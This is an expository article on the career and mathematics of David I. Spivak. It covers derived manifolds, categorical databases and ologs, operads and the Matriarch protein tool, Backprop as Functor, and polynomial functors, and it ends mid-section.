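# David I. Spivak: career, mathematics and the founding of the Topos Institute

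## Career in outline and doctoral work on derived manifolds

David I. Spivak is an American mathematician who works on category theory and its uses outside pure mathematics. He trained as a topologist, studying the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, and his doctoral thesis introduced derived manifolds, which generalise the smooth spaces of ordinary geometry. He is better known for ologs, diagrams in which people write down what they know about a subject, and for the Topos Institute, a research nonprofit he co-founded with Brendan Fong in 2019.

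Spivak took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the University of Maryland in 2000 and a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oregon from 2007 to 2010, then spent ten years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as a postdoc until 2013 and as a research scientist until 2020. Before he went to MIT, he had begun to move from topology to the mathematics of information and, as he recalls in *A networked world* (Spivak, 2015), had received no job offers after Oregon. The full set of dates comes from a secondary source, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. David I. Spivak*, but other records are consistent with them. The Topos Institute's *David Spivak* gives the same year for the doctorate and mentions a decade at MIT, and Spivak's *Talks*, on his website, lists talks at Oregon in November 2009 and at MIT in September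 2010.

The Lifeboat Foundation names Peter Teichner and Jacob Lurie as Spivak's doctoral supervisors. But in the acknowledgments of the paper based on his thesis, Spivak describes Lurie as "essentially" his adviser and credits him with suggesting the project. Teichner's role was to propose that Spivak move to Boston and work with Lurie directly.

### Manifolds, categories and functors

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. The surface of the Earth is the usual example, since every town has a flat street map even though the globe is not flat. A circle is a manifold of dimension 1 and a sphere is a manifold of dimension 2. A figure eight is not a manifold, because its crossing point does not look like a piece of a line at any magnification. Spivak's manifolds are also smooth, which means calculus works on them.

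A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose to give an arrow from A to C. Composition is associative, and each object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Smooth manifolds form a category whose arrows are the smooth maps. A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition. One functor sends each smooth manifold to its underlying topological space, dropping the structure that makes calculus possible. In notes for a talk, Spivak (2011) explains that mathematicians invented category theory to connect topology with algebra, and that it then became a common language for much of mathematics.

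Category theory can define an intersection without mentioning points. Suppose A and B both lie inside M. A map from an object X into the intersection is then a pair of maps, one from X to A and one from X to B, that agree in M. An object with this property is called a pullback, or fibre product. The definition makes sense in every category, but the pullback may not exist, and in the category of manifolds it often does not.

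### When intersections go wrong

Two planes in three-dimensional space normally meet in a line. In general, shapes of dimensions a and b in a space of dimension m should meet in something of dimension a + b − m, which for the planes is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The intersection is a manifold of this dimension when the shapes are transverse, meaning that at each common point the directions along one and the directions along the other together span every direction in the surrounding space.

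When two shapes do not meet transversally, their intersection may not be a manifold of the expected dimension. The saddle surface z = xy meets the plane z = 0 in a pair of crossing lines, which is not a manifold, and a plane meets itself in a plane, which is a manifold of the wrong dimension. The classical solution is to move one of the shapes slightly so that they meet transversally, but this requires an arbitrary choice and changes the original intersection.

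A single equation on a line shows the trouble. The equation should remove one dimension, so its solutions should have dimension 1 − 1 = 0.

The equations x² = 0 and x = 0 have the same single solution, the point x = 0, but they behave differently when the 0 on the right is replaced by a small nonzero number t. The equation x = t still has one solution, whereas x² = t has two when t is positive and none when t is negative. The difference also appears in the ring of functions on each solution set. Any smooth function f can be written as f(0) + f′(0)x + x²g(x) for some smooth g. Setting x² to zero leaves only the numbers f(0) and f′(0), so the ring has dimension 2. For the equation x = 0, only f(0) remains and the dimension is 1.

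Every point of the line solves the equation 0 = 0, so the solution set has dimension 1, but the count predicts 0. The ring of functions doesn't help this time, because it is the ring of functions on the line, the same as if there were no equation.

A standard algebraic construction, the Koszul complex, handles both cases. For the equation h = 0, it adds a new symbol ε one level above the functions on the line and defines the boundary of gε to be gh for each function g. Level zero then consists of functions modulo multiples of h, and level one consists of those gε whose boundary is zero. If h is x², level zero is the two-dimensional ring just described, and level one contains only 0, because gx² = 0 forces g = 0. If h is 0, level zero contains all functions on the line, and level one contains a second copy of them, because every gε has boundary zero. This second copy comes from the redundant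 equation. The derived version of x² = 0 is therefore a point with a first derivative attached, and the derived version of 0 = 0 is a line with one redundant equation, which lowers its dimension from 1 to 0.

Spivak (2008), in *Derived Smooth Manifolds*, takes the second case further. The x-axis in the plane is the solution set of y = 0. It is also the common solution set of the five equations y = 0, 2y = 0, 3y = 0, y² = 0 and 0 = 0. The single equation gives a derived manifold of dimension 2 − 1 = 1, while the five equations give one of dimension 2 − 5 = −3. Spivak points out that a closed set does not in general determine a derived manifold, because the result also depends on the equations used to define the set.

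### The construction and the theorem

The thesis, *Quasi-Smooth Derived Manifolds*, dates from spring 2007. The paper reformulates and simplifies it. The *Duke Mathematical Journal* published the paper's final version in May 2010 (Spivak, 2010).

A derived manifold is a space made by patching together local models. Each local model is defined by k smooth equations on n-dimensional Euclidean space and has "virtual dimension" n − k, whether or not the equations are independent. Each open region of a derived manifold carries a C∞-ring, an algebraic system whose elements can be added, multiplied and put into any smooth function, such as the sine or the exponential. These rings are homotopical, which means that where ordinary algebra records only that two elements are equal, they record a path between the elements, then paths between paths, and so on. Two reasons for the same equality can therefore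 stay distinct, so a redundant equation still affects the ring. Spivak describes a derived manifold as "a smooth, homotopical version of a scheme", a scheme being the basic kind of space in algebraic geometry.

Spivak gives a short proof that derived manifolds have to form a higher category, in which the arrows between two objects form a space and not just a set. He intersects the point 0 on a line with itself. In an ordinary category the pullback is the same single point, whose class sits in degree 1. But the expected dimension is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the product of the point's class with itself sits in degree 2, so the two classes cannot match. Sliding one copy of the point along the line also shows the mismatch, since the copies then do not meet at all. *Derived Manifolds as Differential Graded Manifolds*, a later account of the field, calls the proof "very elegant".

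The classes in this argument are cobordism classes. Two compact manifolds (roughly, manifolds of finite extent with no missing edges) are cobordant if together they form the whole boundary of a compact manifold one dimension higher. One circle is cobordant to two, for example, because the waist and cuffs of a pair of trousers form its whole boundary. Two points are cobordant to the empty manifold because they are the ends of an interval, but a single point is not, because a compact curve always has an even number of ends. For submanifolds of M, the connecting manifold must also come with a map to M. The fundamental class [A] of a compact submanifold A is the class of everything cobordant to it in this sense, and such classes can be added and multiplied.

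When A and B are transverse, [A] · [B] = [A ∩ B]. Spivak's main theorem is that there is a category of derived manifolds in which this formula holds for all compact submanifolds, transverse or not. He also requires that the classical cobordism ring embed in the derived one, so that distinct classes stay distinct. Without this requirement, the formula could be satisfied trivially by declaring everything cobordant.

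The proof starts by placing a compact derived manifold inside a Euclidean space of high enough dimension, much as one does for ordinary manifolds. There it is the zero set of a section of a vector bundle, a rule that picks a vector at each point from a space attached to that point. One deforms the section until it meets zero transversely. The zeros swept out along the way form a derived cobordism between the original object and a smooth manifold. Spivak credits the idea to Maxim Kontsevich and says Lurie explained it to him.

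Spivak's proof still uses nudging, but users of the theorem need not repeat it. The theory adds no new cobordism classes, since he proves that the derived ring is isomorphic to the classical one. It does make A ∩ B a definite geometric object with the right class, without anyone having to choose a perturbation. For x² = 0 the right class is zero, because x² = t has either two solutions or none for nonzero t, whereas treating the intersection as an ordinary point would give the wrong class. When the core circle of a Möbius band is intersected with itself, the result is still a circle as a set, but its virtual dimension is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Its class is that of one point, since any pushed-off copy of the core that crosses the original cleanly does so an odd number of times.

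Two of Spivak's examples show what the new objects are like. In the first, slicing the surface of a doughnut at the height where the cross-section changes from one circle to two gives a figure eight. As a derived manifold, it has dimension 1 and is cobordant both to one circle and to a pair, but equivalent to neither. The second example is a smooth surface of degree d in three-dimensional complex projective space. Its class in K-theory, another system for assigning classes to shapes, is d times the class of a plane, minus d(d − 1)/2 times that of a line, plus d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 times that of a point. Replacing the surface with d planes explains the formula. Their union is not smooth, but the single equation that cuts it out defines a derived manifold cobordant to the surface. The formula then follows the pattern of inclusion and exclusion, adding the planes, subtracting the lines where pairs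 of them meet, and adding back the points where three meet.

Spivak acknowledges the theorem's limits in the paper. He proves that a suitable category exists, but not that it is unique. The category contains intersections inside an ordinary manifold, but not always those inside a derived manifold. He also corrects what he calls a common misconception, that shapes made by collapsing part of a manifold to a point naturally become derived manifolds.

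### Work with Dugger, and what others made of the theory

At Oregon Spivak also worked with Dan Dugger, whose advice on rewriting the thesis he acknowledges. Their two papers, *Rigidification of quasi-categories* and *Mapping spaces in quasi-categories*, appeared back to back in *Algebraic & Geometric Topology* in 2011. Both concern the foundations of derived geometry and have no direct bearing on intersections. A quasi-category is a form of higher category in which the composite of two arrows is not unique, but further data ensure that the choice of composite does not matter. A simplicial category has a space of arrows between any two objects and a strict rule of composition. According to the entry *David Isaac Spivak* in nLab, a reference work for category theorists, the papers treat the relation between these two forms and the spaces of arrows inside a quasi-category.

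Spivak also wrote a third piece on topology that was never published in a journal. It gives a way to turn fuzzy simplicial sets into spaces with distances. A fuzzy simplicial set is a shape made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, in which each piece has a strength. Spivak warns on his home page that the draft may contain errors, and links to a corrected treatment by David Wegmann. The draft nevertheless drew the attention of the creators of UMAP, a widely used method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions.

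Other mathematicians, meanwhile, took up derived manifolds. In August 2008 the post *Spivak on Derived Manifolds*, on the group blog *The n-Category Café*, described the thesis as the start of "derived differential geometry", after a decade in which mainly algebraic geometers had used the derived approach. Much of the later work aimed to simplify the theory or enlarge the category. Dennis Borisov and Justin Noel showed that more ordinary sheaves of rings could replace Spivak's homotopy sheaves. Dominic Joyce built a separate theory of "d-manifolds", which form a 2-category, meaning that there are arrows between arrows but no higher levels of arrows.

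The two gaps Spivak left, uniqueness and repeated intersections, were connected. *The universal property of derived geometry* (2017) uses his list of axioms to guide its own theory, but works in a category that contains intersections of intersections to any depth. David Carchedi and Pelle Steffens, in *On the Universal Property of Derived Manifolds* (2019), characterise such a category up to equivalence. Roughly, it is the most economical higher category that contains the smooth manifolds, has all finite intersections and leaves transverse intersections unchanged. They also define an enlarged variant of Spivak's model and prove that it is equivalent to theirs. The enlarged model still contains his original objects, now called "quasi-smooth", subject to mild finiteness conditions. This is good evidence that his construction does not depend on the machinery he chose, though the uniqueness theorem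 applies to the larger category rather than the one in his paper. He had known of the larger category and deliberately excluded it, because the product formula in cobordism does not extend to it.

Spivak had hoped that derived manifolds would spare researchers "annoying transversality arguments" in subjects such as Floer homology, which studies the often non-transverse spaces of solutions to differential equations. Joyce's version has been applied mainly in the nearby field of symplectic topology. In physics, *Towards non-perturbative BV-theory via derived differential geometry* (2023) slightly generalises the derived manifolds of Spivak and of Carchedi and Steffens, and applies them to the Batalin–Vilkovisky formalism, a method for quantising theories in which the same physical state has many descriptions.

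## The turn to databases and ologs at MIT

### Why Spivak changed subject

Spivak traces his change of subject to 2007, the year he finished his doctorate. He was reading Mark C. Taylor's *The Moment of Complexity* (2001), a book about networks, complexity and culture, and came to think that the World Wide Web had given the planet something like a brain. In *A networked world*, he recalls thinking, "we've got to steer this thing!" Taylor had argued that growing complexity would make the world harder to understand. Spivak concluded that a society unable to agree on basic facts could not make good decisions. His example was global warming, which nearly all credible scientists accepted while the public still argued about whether it was happening. He gives the same starting point in *A 15-year history of my research program, in 10 minutes* (2022), a Topos Institute video talk.

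Spivak reasoned that groups steer themselves by using information, so he wanted a mathematical account of what information is. Claude Shannon's information theory did not help, because Shannon treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and deliberately set aside its meaning. Spivak was interested in meaning, and in how two people with differently wired brains manage to share it. He thought a category might represent a body of information and a functor might represent communication between two such bodies. He started with databases because they store information.

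The change was risky. He wrote his papers for intelligent lay readers rather than mathematicians, and no university offered him a job after Oregon. Then an official at the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), who had a PhD in algebraic geometry, offered him a grant "out of the clear blue sky". Spivak also credits Haynes Miller, a topologist at MIT, for his help. Two consecutive ONR grants made most of his work on information possible, Spivak (2013) writes in *Categorical approach to agent interaction*, a proposal to the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR).

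### Databases as categories

Spivak first modeled databases using topology. In "simplicial databases" (2009), tables are pieces of a geometric shape, glued together where they share data. A line segment between two points represents a one-way airline ticket, and two segments glued in opposite directions represent a return ticket. He then came to see foreign keys, which are columns whose entries refer to rows of another table, as essential. If tables are objects and foreign keys are arrows, the layout of a database is a category.

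Spivak (2010), in *Functorial Data Migration*, illustrates this with a small company that has three employees and two departments.

| Employee | Department | Manager | Last name | First name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | q10 | 103 | Hilbert | David |
| 102 | x02 | 102 | Russell | Bertrand |
| 103 | q10 | 103 | Turing | Alan |

| Department | Name | Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| q10 | Sales | 101 |
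| x02 | Production | 102 |

The schema is the layout without the data. Its objects are Employee, Department and some one-column lists of names. It has six arrows, one for each column apart from the row labels. "Manager" is an arrow from Employee to itself, "department" goes from Employee to Department, and "secretary" goes from Department back to Employee.

The company also has two rules, that an employee's manager works in the same department as the employee and that a department's secretary works in that department. Each rule is an equation between paths of arrows. For the first, going from an employee to their manager and then to the manager's department must give the same result as going straight to the employee's department. Hilbert and his manager, Turing, both work in q10. If Hilbert's manager were Russell, the longer path would end at x02 and the data would break the rule. For the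 second, going from a department to its secretary and then to the secretary's department must lead back to the original department.

The schema is a category C, because a graph of boxes and arrows cannot express these equations. The data is a functor from C to Set, the category of sets and functions. The functor sends Employee to the set {101, 102, 103} and "manager" to the function that maps 101 to 103 and maps 102 and 103 to themselves. Because functors preserve composition, any equation that holds in the schema must hold in the data. Database designers often leave such checks to other software, but Spivak argues that they belong in the schema.

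Spivak later learned that the idea of databases as categories was not new, and he credits it to Rosebrugh and others. Most earlier models used sketches, which are categories with extra structure. Sketches can express more than plain categories, but maps between them do not generally provide the operations Spivak wanted for moving data. *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (2012) says that Rosebrugh and colleagues had already found two of the three operations, Σ and Π, but had not identified the third, Δ, as adjoint to both.

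### Moving data from one schema to another

Organisations often need to move data into a new layout. In Spivak's model, a translation from an old schema C to a new schema D is a functor F, which sends tables to tables and columns to columns or paths of columns. Every such functor gives three operations on data.

Suppose C has two tables that contain only row labels, D has one such table, and F sends both of C's tables to D's.

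- **Δ, the pullback,** goes backwards, from D to C. It copies the one table into both places, so a table of four rows becomes two tables of four rows.
- **Σ, the sum,** goes forwards and puts the rows of both tables into one. Tables of 3 and 2 rows give 3 + 2 = 5 rows.
- **Π, the product,** also goes forwards but makes a row for every pair. The same tables give 3 × 2 = 6 rows.

*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), a later textbook by Spivak and Brendan Fong, gives "duplicate", "sum" and "product" as mnemonics for the Greek letters. In its example, Δ copies every row of a table of airline seats into both Economy and First Class. An airline is unlikely to want every seat in both classes, so a mathematically correct migration can still be unsuitable in practice.

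Σ and Π are determined by their relation to Δ. Let J be a table of four rows in the new schema. A function from the five-row sum to J is a pair of functions to J, one from the three-row table and one from the two-row table, so there are 4⁵ = 4³ × 4² = 1,024 of them. A function from J to the six-row product is also a pair of functions, one from J to each of the old tables, so there are 6⁴ = 3⁴ × 2⁴ = 1,296. In general, for data I on C and J on D, maps from Σ(I) to J correspond to maps from I to Δ(J), and maps from J to Π(I) correspond to maps from Δ(J) to I. Only one result for Σ and one for Π can satisfy this for every J, apart from the naming of rows. Category theorists call Σ the left adjoint of Δ and Π the right adjoint.

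In Spivak's example, one table lists the names and social security numbers of three people, and another lists the names and salaries of four. The new schema has a single table with all of these columns. Π gives only two rows, for Sue Smith and Alice Jones, the only people whose names appear in both tables. Without the shared name columns, Π would give 3 × 4 = 12 rows. Σ gives seven rows and fills the gaps with placeholders such as "T1-001.Salary", which a user can replace when the real value is known.

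Sue Smith and Alice Jones each appear twice among those seven rows because nothing in the schema requires Σ to merge the duplicates. *Algebraic Data Integration* (2015), which develops the theory further, includes an example where the schema does require merging. A rule in the new schema makes each amphibian count as a single animal, so Σ combines the rows and then merges the duplicates.

*Category theory for scientists (Old version)* (2013), the draft of Spivak's first textbook, presents the three operations as covering almost all the basic operations on databases. Moving data to another schema and back can lose some of it. For example, Π dropped Bob Smith's record, and Δ cannot restore it. Spivak notes that a round trip is guaranteed to restore the original data only if the two schemas are equivalent as categories.

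### Ologs

Spivak wanted ordinary people, especially scientists, to write down what they knew as categories and link these categories with functors. Few of them knew any category theory, so he labeled the objects and arrows with everyday phrases. He called the result an olog, short for "ontology log" and a play on "blog". *Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2011) set out the theory and was published in *PLOS ONE* in 2012.

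A simple olog has a box labelled "a moon", an arrow labelled "orbits" and a box labelled "a planet", which together read "a moon orbits a planet". The arrow must be a function, so each moon must orbit exactly one planet, but several moons can orbit the same planet, as Phobos and Deimos both orbit Mars. "A person has a child" is not a valid arrow, because some people have several children and others have none. An olog can instead represent this relationship with a box for "a pair (p, c) where c is a child of p", with one arrow to the person and another to the child.

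Ologs can also record facts, as equations between paths. Spivak and Kent draw an arrow labelled "has as parents" from "a person" to "a pair (w, m) where w is a woman and m is a man". A second arrow goes from the pair to "a woman", and a third, "has as mother", goes directly from "a person" to "a woman". A check mark inside the triangle means that the two routes are equal. In their sample data, Cain's parents are Eve and Adam and his mother is Eve, so both routes lead from Cain to Eve. Changing "Eve" to another name in only one of these entries would break the equation. Each box can serve as a database table and each arrow as a column, so an olog is also a design for a database.

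The rules test whether an olog is well formed, not whether it is true. Spivak and Kent give the example of an olog in which every marriage joins a man and a woman. They write that a reader who disagrees has a different world-view, and that neither person's olog is defective. Ologs do not settle the disputes over facts that had worried Spivak in 2007, though they can show exactly where two people differ.

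Spivak expected the links between ologs to spread accurate knowledge. People with accurate knowledge would be more successful, and others would want to learn from them, which would require them to align their own ologs with the accurate ones. But this assumes that people can tell whose success comes from accurate knowledge, and that they would rather learn from those people than from people who already agree with them.

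### Proteins and text messages

Spivak's work on ologs led him to collaborate with Markus Buehler, a materials scientist at MIT who needed more precise descriptions of protein materials than English prose allowed. By early 2013 they had published four papers together, two of them comparing proteins with music.

Spivak, Giesa and colleagues (2011), in *Category Theoretic Analysis of Hierarchical Protein Materials and Social Networks*, compared two protein filaments with two imaginary communication networks. They described each filament as a chain of "bricks" joined by "glue". A beta-sheet nanocrystal, a structure found in silk, is brittle because it comes apart once a piece of glue breaks. A beta-helix also has a "lifeline", a stronger connection that stays slack until the glue fails, so the helix can stretch much further and is ductile.

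For the network, the researchers imagined 100 people in a row of soundproof rooms, passing messages from one end to the other by text. An experimenter adds more and more noise to the texts, and the network fails when it delivers less than one message an hour. This happens as soon as the noise breaks the wireless links, unless the rooms have passageways that let people walk next door and deliver the message by voice.

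| Part of the olog | Protein filament | Messaging network |
|---|---|---|
| Brick | Cluster of amino acids | Person with a transceiver |
| Glue | Cluster of hydrogen bonds | Wireless link |
| Lifeline | Protein backbone | Passageway |
| Extension | Stretching | Noise |
| Brittle system | Beta-sheet nanocrystal | Network without passageways |
| Ductile system | Beta-helix | Network with passageways |

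One olog describes both cases, with 23 types of thing and 17 declared equations between paths. It defines eight of the types as pullbacks, the construction that also defines intersections. A ductile system, for example, is a system paired with two numbers: the extension at which the whole system fails and the much smaller extension at which its glue fails.

Anything that follows from the olog alone must be true of both the proteins and the networks. But the researchers designed the network to match, writing that it "was contrived to fit the olog of the protein", so the match is not a discovery about either. The olog includes, as an arrow, the hypothesis that lifelines make a system ductile, but it does not explain why they do. For proteins, that hypothesis rests on earlier computer simulations. The olog also contains no measured strengths, so it cannot predict when a particular filament will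 break. A harder test would be to take two systems already studied separately and use a shared olog to predict something new about one of them. Spivak and colleagues expected whole ologs to match only rarely, but thought that scientists would often be able to reuse parts of them.

### What became of the network of ologs

Spivak and Kent wanted every laboratory to write its own olog. A citation would then be a functor showing exactly which concepts in two ologs correspond. They also imagined an olog of US law in which a tenant could look up whether her landlord had to repair the refrigerator. In 2008 Spivak had thought of publicising the idea by sitting down with Barack Obama and Sarah Palin to draw ologs of their political beliefs.

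There is no sign that a public network of this kind ever formed. By 2015 Spivak was describing the plan in the past tense and had moved on to other mathematics, partly because ologs were poorly suited to processes nested inside other processes.

Specialists did take up ologs. *Gene ologs* (2019) applies them to the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. *Toward formalizing ologs* (2015) develops the theory further, with funding from ONR, AFOSR and NASA. *Knowledge Representation in Bicategories of Relations* (2017) introduces "relational ologs", whose arrows need not be functions, so "a person has a child" is a valid arrow. It also identifies description logic, a family of logical languages for representing knowledge, as the approach that was already dominant. Spivak and Kent had not compared the expressive power of ologs with that of OWL, the web's ontology language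 and a member of this family.

In his 2013 funding proposal, Spivak reported that Allen Brown of Microsoft had begun to build ologs into a forthcoming storage system, and that the drug company Amgen was expected to use it. The proposal does not show that the system reached users.

The closest thing to the original idea is now CatColab, a web tool from the Topos Institute in which people build models together. Users choose a formal language suited to their subject, and the institute gives database schemas as one example. The February 2025 release described in Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) added personal accounts and better ways to store and share models. But the tool is for modellers in science and engineering rather than the general public, and it was still in early alpha that May, according to Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025).

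### A textbook and a company

Spivak also set out to teach scientists the mathematics itself. In spring 2013 he gave a course at MIT called Category Theory for Scientists, and he posted the draft textbook online that February. *Spivak on Category Theory* (Bartlett, 2013) introduced the draft to readers of *The n-Category Café* within weeks. MIT Press published the book in 2014 as *Category Theory for the Sciences*, and Spivak offers a free copy on his website.

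In *Category Theory*, notes for a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Spivak explains why he thought scientists needed the subject. He treats each discipline as a category. Its objects are the forms the discipline works with, its arrows are the permitted moves between them, and its equations record when different moves have the same outcome. A functor can then carry a problem from one discipline to another without losing the reasoning. Category theory already did this between branches of mathematics, and Spivak was "betting" that it could do the same in science.

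The American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics both published reviews of the book. In a third review, for the Mathematical Association of America, the topologist Nick Scoville described it as the first book on category theory for a general audience of scientists. He praised its pictures and exercises and called it "a gem that will endure", but left open whether scientists would start to use categories and functors in their work.

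Ryan Wisnesky, a computer scientist, developed CQL, a query language based on category theory, while he was a postdoc in MIT's mathematics department. He, Spivak and the entrepreneur Eric Daimler founded Conexus AI to sell data integration based on this database research. Two business directories, The Org's *Ryan Wisnesky* and BounceWatch's *Conexus AI*, date the company to 2015, and BounceWatch lists 12 employees. Conexus now describes its business as "trust infrastructure for enterprise AI". It serves large companies with complicated data and also sells CitationGuard, a tool for individual lawyers. In 2026 Conexus listed Spivak as chief scientist and credited him with discovering that category theory applies to information systems, though he credits Rosebrugh and others with applying it to databases first.

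## Operads, polynomial functors and the later books

### Recipes within recipes

Spivak stopped relying on ologs because, although an olog could list the steps of a recipe, he found it hard to record in one that each step was itself a recipe. Chopping the carrots for a soup, for example, involves getting out a knife and a board, putting a carrot on the board and cutting it. He wanted mathematics in which a whole made of parts can become a part of something larger, and he found it in operads, which topologists had invented in the 1970s. The official behind his first grant also backed this project.

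An operad is like a category whose arrows can start from several objects at once. An arrow from X₁, …, Xₖ to Y is a way of arranging k parts, of kinds X₁ to Xₖ, into a whole of kind Y. If each part is itself an arrangement of smaller parts, composition gives the arrangement of all the smaller parts in Y. Composition is associative, so when there are several levels of parts, the result is the same whichever levels are combined first.

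Spivak (2013), in *The operad of wiring diagrams*, works out the example he has used most. An object is a circle with some wires sticking out. An arrow is a drawing of small circles inside a large one, with a set of cables. Each wire on any circle attaches to exactly one cable, and wires on the same cable are connected. To compose diagrams, one draws a further diagram inside each small circle, then erases those circles and keeps the connections. Cables that met at an erased circle become a single cable. The result is again a large circle with small ones inside it. Spivak's slogan for this is "a wiring diagram of wiring diagrams is a wiring diagram". Similarly, if a soup recipe is drawn as a diagram, a cook can replace the box for chopping carrots with a diagram of its own, and the result is still a recipe for soup.

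A diagram shows only how parts connect. A functor from the operad to sets specifies what can go in each circle and what each arrangement produces. Suppose a circle has wires x, y and z and holds the relation xy = z between integers. If x and y share a cable and only z leads outside, the diagram describes the perfect squares. If z connects to a circle that holds only the number 9, and x and y lead outside, it describes the pairs of integers whose product is 9. Spivak uses both as examples of database queries. Two copies of the diagram for squares, wired to a circle for addition, describe the sums of two squares, such as 25 = 9 + 16. Because the functor preserves composition, finding the squares first and then adding them gives the same answer as erasing the intermediate circles and solving the whole diagram at once.

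Some operads have no wires. *Applied Category Theory* (Spivak, 2023), a set of slides for engineers at Chevron, includes an operad whose arrangements are probability distributions. If a coin flip decides whether to roll a die or draw a card, the nested distribution has six outcomes of probability 1/12 and 52 of probability 1/104.

### Building proteins from instructions

Proteins are nested much as recipes are. Collagen is an array of fibres, each fibre is a triple helix, each strand is itself a helix, and each unit of a strand is an amino acid. Spivak and Buehler worked with the engineer Tristan Giesa and with Ravi Jagadeesan, who joined as a high-school student, on a program for designing such structures. Jagadeesan wrote most of the code, according to MIT News' *A new molecular design approach*.

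The program is a Python library called Matriarch, short for "materials architecture". In *Matriarch* (2015), Giesa, Jagadeesan and colleagues describe an operad whose objects are types of protein building block and whose arrows are instructions such as "attach", "twist" and "array". A user can chain amino acids together, twist the chain into a helix, overlay three helices to make collagen, join several copies end to end, and twist the result into a helix of helices. Matriarch then outputs the atoms' positions as a starting point for a simulation. On the software's home page, Jagadeesan, Spivak and colleagues say that users don't need to know category theory.

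As a test, the researchers took a stretch of 57 amino acids from each strand of rat collagen. In one strand, they replaced 18 of the amino acids with other sequences from collagen and elastin, making nine variants. In simulation, the original and all nine variants settled into triple helices. The original was the stiffest when first stretched, but after the molecules had unfolded, some variants were much stiffer than others. The researchers warn that the structures are not necessarily stable.

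The team told MIT News that the study would have been nearly impossible with existing software. They were more cautious in the paper, which mentions that an older program, THeBuSCR, also builds triple helices from any sequence. Matriarch's advantage was that it could also nest those helices inside larger structures. It worked only for proteins and gave users little control over amino acid side chains. Giesa and colleagues believed Matriarch was the first use of operads in the natural sciences.

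### Time, learning and a second textbook

A wiring diagram does not specify how its parts behave over time. Patrick Schultz and Spivak addressed this in *Temporal Type Theory* (2017), which became a book in 2019. They represent a kind of behaviour by assigning to each interval of time the set of things that could happen during it. A record of a plane's altitude over an hour, for example, contains a record for any ten minutes of that hour, and two records that agree where they overlap join into a longer one. Mathematicians call such an assignment a sheaf. The sheaves form a topos, a category similar enough to the category of sets to have its own logic.

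An engineer can use this logic to write a contract for each component and try to prove that the contracts together guarantee a property of the whole system. Spivak's talks on the subject in 2017 and 2018 covered systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, and one used the US national airspace as an example.

Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) applied composition to machine learning in *Backprop as Functor*. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights after each training example, and backpropagation is the standard way to work out the adjustments layer by layer. They treat each layer as a "learner", which computes an output, updates its weights, and sends back a "request", an input that would have produced a better output. The previous layer uses that request as its target.

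Suppose two layers multiply their inputs by weights of 2 and 3. The input 1 becomes 2 and then 6, but the correct answer is 5. The error is half the squared difference, and the step size is 0.1.

- The second layer is too high by 1. It lowers its weight by 0.1 × 1 × 2, from 3 to 2.8, and requests the input 2 − 1 × 3 = −1.
- The first layer gave 2 and now has the target −1, so it is too high by 3. It lowers its weight by 0.1 × 3 × 1, from 2 to 1.7.

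Applying gradient descent to the two layers as a single function gives the same new weights, 1.7 and 2.8. The theorem extends this to parametrised functions in general. For a fixed step size and a suitable error function, gradient descent is a functor from these functions to learners. The theorem explains why training can proceed one layer at a time, but it does not make training faster or more accurate, since the functor reproduces a method engineers already used.

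Fong and Spivak also wrote *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory* (2019), the Cambridge University Press edition of *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*. It needs little mathematical background and introduces much of the theory through applications. New Books Network recommends it to readers of all backgrounds and describes it as a gateway to more specialised fields.

### Polynomials as interfaces

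The connections in an ordinary wiring diagram never change. In *Mode dependent dynamical systems and polynomial functors*, an outline for a talk at MIT, Spivak (2020) lists cases where connections do change: eyes open and close, things break when pulled too hard, and workers in a bureaucracy are sometimes busy and sometimes ready. Fixed wiring had also limited a NASA project, because the connections between planes change over time. Spivak wanted systems that could change their own connections depending on their internal state.

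Spivak found what he needed in polynomial functors. The idea seems to have originated with the mathematician André Joyal, as Niu and Spivak acknowledge in *Polynomial Functors* (2023). Some computer scientists already knew the same objects as "containers". Spivak's contribution has been to interpret them as interfaces and develop the consequences.

In this reading, each term of a polynomial is a possible output that an outsider can see, and its exponent is the set of inputs then accepted. Niu and Spivak's example is a coin jar with a slot. When the slot is open, the jar accepts a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter, and when it is closed, it accepts nothing. The interface is y⁴ + y⁰, or y⁴ + 1. It is a functor because any set can take the place of y. A two-element set gives 2⁴ + 1 = 17 elements, one for each way of labelling the four coins with the two elements, plus one for the closed jar.

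A map from one polynomial to another sends each output of the first to an output of the second. It sends every input that the second accepts at that output back to an input of the first.

A machine with state set S is a map from S·y^S to an interface p. The polynomial S·y^S has one term for each state, and the exponent of each term is the set of possible next states. The map therefore assigns an output to each state (the readout rule) and a next state to each state and accepted input (the update rule). Computer scientists call this a Moore machine if every state accepts the same inputs.

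Suppose a lamp has two states, off and on, two outputs, dark and bright, and two inputs, press and wait. Its interface is 2y². A readout rule chooses one of two outputs for each of the two states, so there are 2² = 4 readout rules. An update rule chooses one of two next states for each of the 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of state and input, so there are 2⁴ = 16 update rules. That makes 4 × 16 = 64 possible machines, including an ordinary lamp and a lamp that ignores its switch.

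The interface y² + y also has two outputs, but the first accepts two inputs and the second only one. When Niu and Spivak's file-reader shows "ready", it accepts a request for any passage of the file, and when it shows "busy", it accepts only the instruction to advance. If there are two passages to choose from, its interface is y² + y, ignoring the characters it displays. Suppose such a machine has two states. A state that shows "ready" needs a next state for each of two inputs, which can be chosen in 2² = 4 ways, and a state that shows "busy" needs only one next state, which can be chosen in 2 ways. Each state therefore has 4 + 2 = 6 possibilities, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 machines.

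A robot on a seven-by-seven grid is a larger example. At each step it can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, diagonals included, but it can't leave the grid. It has nine options in the interior, six along an edge and four in a corner, so its interface is 25y⁹ + 20y⁶ + 4y⁴.

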